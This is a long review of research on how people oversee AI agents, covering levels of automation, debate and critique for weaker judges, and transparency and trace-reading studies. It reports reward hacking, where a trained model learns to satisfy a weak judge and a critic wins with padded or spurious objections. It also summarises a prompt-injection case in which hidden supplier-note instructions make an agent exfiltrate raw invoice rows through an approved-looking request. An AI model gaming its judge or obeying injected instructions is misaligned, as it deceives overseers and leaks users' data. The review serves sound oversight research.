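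The agent that asked for instructions had the lowest average score, and people responded to only 27% of its questions. Several said they had missed its messages because they were busy with their own part of the job, so those messages did not add to observability. They also disliked suggestions that they change what they were doing, even when they wanted the agent to show more initiative.

Burden has also fallen in experiments with LLM agents. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students solved programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and with OpenHands, an agent that writes and runs code by itself. With the agent, correctness rose by an average of 35%, and the students spent about half as much time. They also reported less mental effort, but said the agent's output needed to be easier to understand.

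In this experiment, the team did better even though the students had trouble following the agent. The researchers had picked problems that existing agents failed to solve alone, so the students had something to add. None of the students had used a coding agent before. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is several generations old. A stronger agent would leave the student less to add and would probably produce more output to understand.

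If full autonomy makes an agent opaque, the natural remedy seems to be to involve people in the work again. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an LLM agent that handled simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the study varied how much people took part in each stage.

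Taking part helped people repair faulty plans and fix mistakes during execution. It also raised their mental load, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plans worse. Most importantly for oversight, it did not help them match their trust to whether the agent was right. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled them. In the blocks game, involvement had at least left people feeling informed, and the agent they were following was always right. In this experiment, involvement added to people's burden without reliably giving them understanding.

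*HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that combine people and agents, compares different degrees of human participation. With GPT-4.1, also an old model by now, the share of research tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 13.3% with no participation to 66.7% with a moderate amount. More participation improved the average further but worsened results on some tasks, where the contributions came too early or were redundant or distracting. These results are consistent with a peak at an intermediate level of autonomy, but they suggest that when the person steps in matters as much as how often.

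### The dispute over levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues used Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which they had criticised the year before, to rank their four versions. The scale gave them little help in ranking the single-moves and combined-moves versions, because the person made every decision in both. For those two, they relied instead on neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can ignore a robot before it becomes unproductive.

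This is a small example of a criticism that interdependence researchers Johnson and colleagues had made in 2011, that designers learn little from knowing an agent's level of autonomy. A designer who knows that the blocks agent is at the top of the autonomy scale still has to work out that it should announce which colour it is fetching.

David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop later versions of the scale, and Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, replied to the critics in 2018. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports their defence as four points:

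- The levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by setting out the ways a person and a machine can share control of a function.
- They let researchers study systematically how automation affects workload, awareness and performance.
- They can change while a system is running, so they do not lock in a fixed division of labour.
- Designers have to decide how much to automate in any case.

The blocks experiment lends some support to the second point. Johnson and colleagues explained its result by interdependence, but they used much the same method as their opponents, the researchers who study levels of autonomy. They varied the level of autonomy and measured workload, reported awareness and performance. The rise in opacity they found also resembles the loss of awareness that those researchers had already reported under heavy automation.

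Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned the evidence behind the levels. Of the 18 studies in a well-known review, they found only four whose participants were not students. Performance on routine work rose with automation in one of the four, fell in another and showed no trend in the other two. In their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators, more automation had no effect on performance and improved awareness. They accepted that levels might predict what happens in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. The blocks game is such a task, so their objection also limits how far its results extend.

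They also described practitioners who had tried the levels and abandoned them. Several airlines had written policies around a strict ladder of automation, then revised them because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful.

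Kaber conceded that results from individual experiments conflicted. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still defended the levels as convenient and as the best that researchers could offer designers until someone produced a replacement. They thought this attitude hindered the search for one. But they also had reservations about the interdependence camp's position, and warned that focusing only on teamwork would narrow a designer's choices too. Sheridan himself doubted that anyone could turn the division of work into a science. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected design to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

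In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) proposed that designers use levels to sketch a system's concept, then coactive design to work out the details and test prototypes. By his account, Endsley also wanted a broader model in which the level was one variable among several.

This division of labour is sensible if the early choice of level allows for the later work. Johnson and colleagues had argued that it often won't, because the abilities a machine needs for joint work depend on how its autonomy is built, so designers have to include them from the start. It would be easy to add a message about the chosen colour to the blocks agent, but it is much harder to add a usable account of its reasons to an agent that has already made hundreds of decisions.

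Level scales have become popular again for LLM agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects three, which grade agents by task performance, the agent's role, and the role left to the user. The scale based on the user's role comes from Feng and colleagues, who separate autonomy from capability and argue that evaluators should measure how much involvement an agent requests. This restores most of the distinction between self-direction and self-sufficiency that the old scale blurred. A designer would still need to know whether the agent asked at the right moments and whether the person could give a useful answer.

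## What an overseer can contribute when the agent is more competent

A person can give an agent a useful answer only if they know something it doesn't, which is less often the case as agents become more competent. Johnson and Vera (2019) nevertheless argued in *No AI Is an Island* that more intelligent machines need more skill at teamwork, because people and machines remain interdependent as the machines advance. But much of their evidence came from machines that needed skilled people's help to work, so some of it may not apply when the agent is more competent than its overseer.

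### The case for teamwork with smarter machines

Johnson and Vera objected to treating automation as simply replacing a person with a machine. The US Navy designed its littoral combat ship to largely sail itself, and the ship operated with about 55 sailors, roughly a third of a frigate's crew. But training those sailors took 18 months instead of six, and the most junior ranks could not sail the ship. It also achieved only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so each sailor got no more done than on a frigate.

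Their other main case is a planning program for NASA's Mars rovers. Engineers entered 500 to 700 activities and about as many constraints, pressed a button, and received the plan that fitted in the most science. They called the program "the blender" because it rearranged everything and left them with a plan they could hardly check or change. They asked for a way to pin activities in place. The designers went further and rewrote the algorithm to disturb the engineers' own arrangement as little as possible. The engineers could then plan much faster than anyone had expected.

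The rover planner is the closest of these examples to a present-day agent. It scheduled better than the engineers did, but still needed them because the science teams could not express every constraint in the form the software required.

Johnson and Vera wrote that people set a system's goals, watch for anomalies, and act as the backup when automation fails. People can still set goals for a more competent agent, because that doesn't require being able to do the work, but acting as backup does. Johnson and Vera cited a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five, but those pilots were able to fly the aeroplane themselves. Someone who could not have written a database migration cannot take over halfway and finish it. They may still spot an anomaly if it shows up in something they understand.

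One of their comparisons no longer holds up well. It contrasted Tesla, which had designed its cars around a driver and was already selling them, with Waymo, which had designed its cars to work without one and had no commercial product. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The passenger still chooses the destination, which fits the part of the argument about goals.

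Interdependence can also be much weaker than a team's score suggests. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired trained agents with people in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup. They counted an interdependence whenever one player's action set up something the other's action needed, such as when one cook put an onion on the counter and the other picked it up. In kitchens where either cook could do the whole job, teams could score well with very few of these interdependencies, and the agents often failed to respond to a partner who was trying to cooperate.

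An agent and a person do not stay interdependent by default. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues trained agents to cooperate more and found no loss of performance. Without better performance, more cooperation is worthwhile only if it has another benefit, such as keeping the person aware of what is going on. If the agent can do all of the work, a case for involving the overseer has to start from what the overseer knows, wants or is responsible for.

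### Centaur chess

Johnson and Vera expected a well-designed combination of people and AI to outperform either alone. Their example was centaur chess, in which a person plays with a computer's help. Average players had occasionally beaten grandmasters this way. But beating a grandmaster doesn't show that the person added anything. For that, the team would also have to beat the same engine playing by itself.

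For some years that was plausible, because engines misjudged certain positions and a person who knew their weaknesses could steer around them. Engines are now far stronger than any grandmaster. People still play with engine help in correspondence chess, where they have days to consider a move, but games between the best players nearly always end in draws, so the results are little help in judging what the person adds. At ordinary tournament speed, a player who overrules a modern engine usually picks a worse move.

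Chess is an unusually harsh test of human involvement because the rules fix the goal, so no player has private information about what counts as winning. A finance manager whose agent is reorganising the company's accounts knows things about the goal that the agent does not.

### Comparing the team with the better party alone

Unlike the chess anecdotes, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares human-AI teams with the person alone and the AI alone. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which researchers measured all three. To put different tasks on one scale, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 means that the team did half a standard deviation worse than what it was compared with.

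| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row shows that people did better with AI than without it, which explains why working with AI can feel like a success. But where the AI was more capable than the person, adding the person made the results worse.

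Cabrera and colleagues tested people on two tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People working with the AI did better than the AI alone only on the task where people were already more accurate than it. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine's answer over their own. That is a hypothesis, though the two results fit it well.

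As the AI improves, it becomes harder for a person to add to its accuracy. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but changes a fraction *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding the person changes accuracy by *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*, so they help only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a person who corrects half its errors helps only if they change less than about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

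The overseer is equally good at spotting errors in those two cases, but false alarms do far more harm in the second. An overseer can avoid some of this harm by sending doubtful work back for another look instead of substituting their own answer. A mistaken objection then only wastes time, provided the agent doesn't give way to every objection.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) thought that the experiments behind the 2024 analysis had given people too little chance to learn, as they explain in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reviewed the 74 papers in that analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants were told whether their answers were right. When people got the AI's explanations but no feedback, the team did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they got both explanations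 and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its uncertainty interval included zero. None of the experiments had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

If Berger and colleagues are right, overseers have little chance to learn when to trust an agent unless they find out which of their approvals were mistakes. But a fault in a finished migration might come to light months later in a customer's complaint, or never.

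Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people working alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 effects because few studies tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, and because publication takes time, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

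These results don't show that a company should leave the agent alone with its billing records, because the person was competing with the AI at a task whose goal and measure of success the researchers had already chosen. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

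The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, since the studies where work was divided may have differed in other ways. It is still a reasonable hint that an overseer should have their own part of the job rather than a say in the agent's part.

### A billing migration, row by row

Suppose a subscription company asks a coding agent to move its billing records to a new database. The overseer is a finance manager who knows the customers and accounts but could not write the migration. The table below is an invented illustration that uses the colours of interdependence analysis.

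| Subtask | Agent as performer | Overseer as supporter | What the colours leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Green | Red | The overseer says what the new system must do and can refuse to let the code run |
| Decide which records may be deleted | Orange: can find old and duplicate records, but doesn't know which ones the company must keep | Orange: knows of disputes and promises that no file mentions | The overseer answers for the deletion |
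| Check that totals match | Yellow: can compare every account, but may repeat its own mistake | Yellow: can compare the results with bank statements | The overseer decides what size of discrepancy is acceptable |
| Choose the downtime | Yellow: can find the quietest hours in the logs | Yellow: knows when invoices go out and which customers would mind | Only the overseer can commit the company to an outage |
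| Roll back | Green | Red | The overseer can order it, and decides how much disruption justifies it |

The finance manager needs a way to order a rollback, even though only the agent can carry it out, because the manager may be the first to know if customers start phoning about double charges. A designer who followed the colours strictly would build nothing to connect the manager with the code or the rollback, since a red supporter cell means that the performer works alone.

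Under Johnson and colleagues' 2014 definitions, a relationship between two parties can exist because one of them lacks a capacity, or because of what they called a regulatory relationship, such as an authority structure that permits or prohibits certain actions. But the colours in the table record only capacity. To show authority as well, a designer could add a column for who has the final say on each row.

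The colours reflect part of what the manager contributes, because knowledge counts as capacity, but they don't reflect responsibility. If the agent had read every contract and email and knew as much about the disputes as the manager did, its cell in the deletion row would turn green and the manager's might well turn red. The manager would still have to approve the deletion, because the company has made the manager responsible for those records.

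Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* that people can own an outcome and answer for it, while AI may not bear those obligations. The Microsoft employees they surveyed disagreed about whether AI should own outcomes at all. An organisation can change which decisions it leaves to AI. For example, the company might let the agent delete exact duplicates without asking but still require the manager's approval for everything else.

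Before deleting customer records, an agent could ask the manager to approve the database command, or it could ask whether any of the customers on the list has an open dispute. The manager is likely to catch a mistake only if asked the second question, because the manager has nothing to contribute on the command but knows about disputes that the agent may not.

The rows also depend on each other. If the manager doesn't mention that one group of customers pays by the quarter, the agent may write sound code for the wrong billing rules, even though the green cell in the first row is accurate.

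### When checking is easier than doing

An overseer who could not have done a task can sometimes check the result easily. This works when somebody can say in advance what a correct result looks like and testing for it takes much less effort or skill than producing it. It also helps a lot if the test doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

The totals in the billing example meet these conditions fairly well. The manager can add up what customers owed before the migration and compare it with the total afterwards. But if the agent has moved one customer's credit to another's account, the totals will still match. A better check compares accounts one at a time, using balances that the manager saved before the agent started.

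Checking a random sample takes less work, and the chance that it will miss errors is easy to calculate. If a fraction *p* of accounts is wrong, a sample of *n* accounts misses every error with a probability of about (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error if 1% of accounts are wrong, but only about a 26% chance if 0.1% are. Sampling is therefore a good way to find widespread faults but often misses rare ones, even when those matter most.

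Formal mathematics has the widest gap between how hard work is to produce and how hard it is to check. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n to the power 2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the 111-page preprint came with a partial machine-checked proof. OpenAI used the proof checker Lean, and people can trust the steps Lean has checked without following them.

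Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. Scientific American, covering an earlier OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, wrote that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalised them. Lean rejects a bad step no matter who wrote it, whereas in most work it would be unwise to let the agent write its own test report.

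Experts still have to check whatever part of a proof nobody has formalised. Somebody also has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what mathematicians mean by the exponent, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. That takes some expertise, though far less than finding the proof. A certificate also doesn't show why the theorem is true. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) to explain the faster method that OpenAI had published in October. Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as trust it, but an overseer who only needs a correct answer doesn't have to understand it.

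Open-ended research is much harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the resulting papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of two and one out of six.

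The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. The reviewers found that the evidence did not support the conclusions. No program could have tested for that in advance. The people who could judge it had spent months on the same questions. A less expert overseer would have received working code and a finished paper, with little sign that anything was wrong.

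The study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same problems, but both models are now behind the best available. Checking may remain difficult even if these failures disappear, because a stronger agent could write a more convincing paper without doing better research.

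The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So a non-expert overseer who read those reviews would have had good reason to doubt the papers, even if they couldn't have found the faults alone.

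### Critics and debates for weaker judges

Researchers have tried to turn this kind of help into a method. In critique, one model looks for faults in another's work and shows them to a judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who can't settle the whole question can settle the narrow point on which the two sides disagree. For comparison, many experiments also include consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer unopposed.

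Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few participants would know well, and about half the judges started with a mistaken belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

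Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). This is good evidence that hearing both sides helps people who start out wrong. Debate is less reassuring as a form of oversight, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Pooling several people's answers by weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but about a third of the group verdicts were still wrong.

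The same debates helped less when the judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models started out knowing far more about the topics than the human judges did, so the debates had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it.

To find out when a critic helps, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They measured how well each judge told right answers from wrong ones. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, which has no critic, in three of the five pairings. In one of the three, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it was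 judging solved 62.5%, yet adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. The judges in these three pairings mainly became less likely to accept wrong answers, which is the error an overseer most needs to avoid.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. When one of them, gpt-oss-20B, heard only from the model defending its answer, it did its own verification in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic present, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge summarised what the critic said instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges that checked were also more capable in general.

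All the judges in that experiment were models, but it is easy to imagine a person having the second problem. An overseer who already feels out of their depth may defer to the critic as an expert, which in effect makes the critic the overseer. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Overseers with little time could therefore spend it checking one good objection.

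The experiments so far used models that had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied models during training, when they can learn a judge's weaknesses. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging which solutions earned a reward. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

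With a critic in the training, accuracy stayed high for much longer. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 points out of 4.7). The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the stability probably matters more, because without an answer key nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and stop the training there.

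The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for explanation. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

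A critic does not stop oversight from getting harder as the gap in ability between overseer and agent widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker party oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success became less likely in every game as the gap grew.

For the billing migration, a second agent could act as the critic. If it names a customer whose credit is now on somebody else's account, the finance manager can look it up, and one confirmed case is enough reason to stop. A general warning that the code may mishandle credits would not help the manager judge it. The critic can do less for the deletion row. It can point out the records that somebody is most likely to need, but it can't know about a promise the manager made to a customer over the phone.

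## Observability: what the overseer can see

In the sense Johnson and colleagues gave the word, an agent is observable only if its overseer can both receive its signals and interpret them. A robot with a dead camera link gives its operator no signals. An agent migrating a billing system might show a finance manager four thousand lines of database commands, but the manager can't catch a mistake in them without being able to interpret them. Printing more commands would not make the agent more observable.

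How much information a person needs depends on their part in the work. A manager deciding whether some customer records can be deleted needs the customers' names and perhaps the dates of their last payments. A programmer investigating the same deletion needs the commands that were run.

An agent often can't tell whether its overseer read a warning, skimmed it or was away when it appeared. If the agent treats silence as agreement, it may carry on with something the overseer would have stopped.

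### Experiments on transparency

Most experiments on observability are called transparency research. A prominent framework is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness, in Endsley's account, means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The SAT model has a level of disclosure for each of these, and each level adds to the one before.

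| Level | What the agent discloses | Example from a migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing and trying to achieve | It is copying the customer table |
| 2 | Its reasons | Invoices refer to customers, so customers go first |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Billing will be offline for 20 minutes |

A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, expanded the model to cover information flowing both ways between humans and machines, because machines were becoming less like tools and more like teammates.

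Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether seeing an agent's reasoning makes people more careful. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. They became complacent again, and performed worse, when they received further information that made the situation ambiguous. In another experiment, where participants also had information about the suggested route, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Perhaps people need an agent's reasons less when they can inspect its suggestion directly.

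*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) has more encouraging results. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of a decision aid that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the aid also showed how it had reached its recommendation and what it projected for each vehicle. In those missions, the students made faster, more accurate decisions, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more.

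Some students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but this gave no overall benefit. When the aid was less confident, these students rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice.

The same article also reports that, in earlier experiments with this kind of task, transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice, and biased them towards agreeing. Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. An overseer's main job is to reject bad advice, so an average gain in accuracy can overstate how much transparency helps with oversight.

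Later results from the same line of work were mixed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that more transparency shortened decisions without making them more accurate. Letting people choose how much to see didn't help either, and they asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions. But when the group pooled its experiments to date, transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

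Reviews covering many tasks have reached different conclusions. The largest, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), covered 81 studies. The 2024 article cites it and two narrative reviews as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was more sceptical. Of the 46 experiments that met the review's criteria, few were similar enough to combine. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, also by Rajabiyazdi, reports that pooling ten comparable studies did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the results for trust or workload, or checked for publication bias.

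These reviews may conflict less than they seem to, because "transparency" covers very different things. Daronnat (2022) found that level 1 explanations improved performance and that level 2 explanations, which give the agent's reasons, increased trust. If this holds more widely, seeing an agent's reasons could make people more willing to accept its work without making them better at judging it. Rajabiyazdi also cites a 2019 study by Skraaning and Jamieson in which disclosure was associated with better-calibrated trust but worse performance as the automation became more capable.

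Unlike many overseers of LLM agents, the students in the vehicle experiments could also see all the information they needed on the screen. With enough time, a student could have chosen the right vehicle without the aid.

### Why traces defeat their readers

An LLM agent can show far more of how it works through a task than these decision aids can. Its trace may contain a plan, pages of reasoning text, every command with its exact settings, each tool's output, screenshots, and messages to other agents. In principle, an overseer could reconstruct most of a run from this trace.

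In practice, few people could keep up with an agent by reading every step. Suppose it takes a step every ten seconds for 45 minutes. An overseer who spends 20 seconds reading each of the 270 steps needs an hour and a half, so they would fall behind if they tried to follow live.

The evidence is also scattered. To find out why some customers are missing after a migration, the manager might need an early message in which the agent planned to skip invalid records, a filter it wrote an hour later, and a row count in the output of another command. None of these looks alarming alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that some of the components that hold this information can change or disappear. It argues that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

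Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list what a user needs to learn from an agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether its actions had side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. A trace may contain most of this information without stating any of it explicitly. In one of their examples, an agent repairs a bug but also removes an unrelated function. The agent has no reason to mention the deletion, so a user reading about the repair has to notice it themselves.

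Overseers respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are often right and save a lot of reading, so they are hard to give up.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people find errors in traces and tried to help them do better. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web, runs code and lists its steps beside a view of the browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company and somewhat familiar with agents.

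The researchers first watched people use the existing display while running three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the people affected noticed.

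Next, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then decided whether the agent's answers were right.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. Judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did badly, since a flowchart makes a process look reasonable while leaving out the details of each step.

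Finally, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a version of the original display.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when correctly spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
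| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. People found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one. Both results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it.

The interface's design is a plausible explanation for the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand, following the agent's reasoning even where it was mistaken. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The new interface made the agent's account easier to navigate but didn't correct its mistakes.

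Participants also had a web browser, and many did the task themselves. An overseer who could not do the task would not have that option and would probably depend more on the ticks.

### The same facts in two layouts

An interface can instead take its facts from a recording of what the agent did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. Later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

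The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
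| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts. The log recorded that the agent had selected raw rows, but readers had to connect that entry with the file the agent was now asking to send. The consequence screen made that connection for them: it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so readers still had to compare it with the user's instructions at the top.

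Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Reorganising those facts cut unsafe approvals from 39 to 29 out of 120. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The layout probably helps, but the interval includes no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

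Real overseers would also see far fewer unsafe requests than the participants did. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the consequence screen, then out of 1,000 requests they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. But people who rarely see a problem tend to stop looking for one, so real overseers would probably refuse fewer legitimate requests and miss more unsafe ones. The participants were also unpaid volunteers reviewing prepared scenarios, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

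The recording system behind the consequence screen may matter more than the screen's layout. It records the agent's commands and their effects, not the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a new file, the system marks it as possibly containing data from everything the agent read to make it, and from everything those sources came from. This is deliberately cautious, so some files will carry a warning although nothing sensitive went into them. But the agent can't hide the origin of the invoice rows by giving the file an innocent name.

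In a separate test without human reviewers, this system detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the recording was complete, but only 64% when it was incomplete. The system can also report that the evidence is insufficient to decide, so an overseer doesn't have to assume that no warning means no violation.

### Searching the evidence with another model

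After an agent has run for several hours, even a well-organised record of its work may be too long for a person to read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI monitors that search the record first and pick out decisions the user should verify. For example, an agent analysing survey data might drop incomplete responses, which may be sensible but changes which people the results describe.

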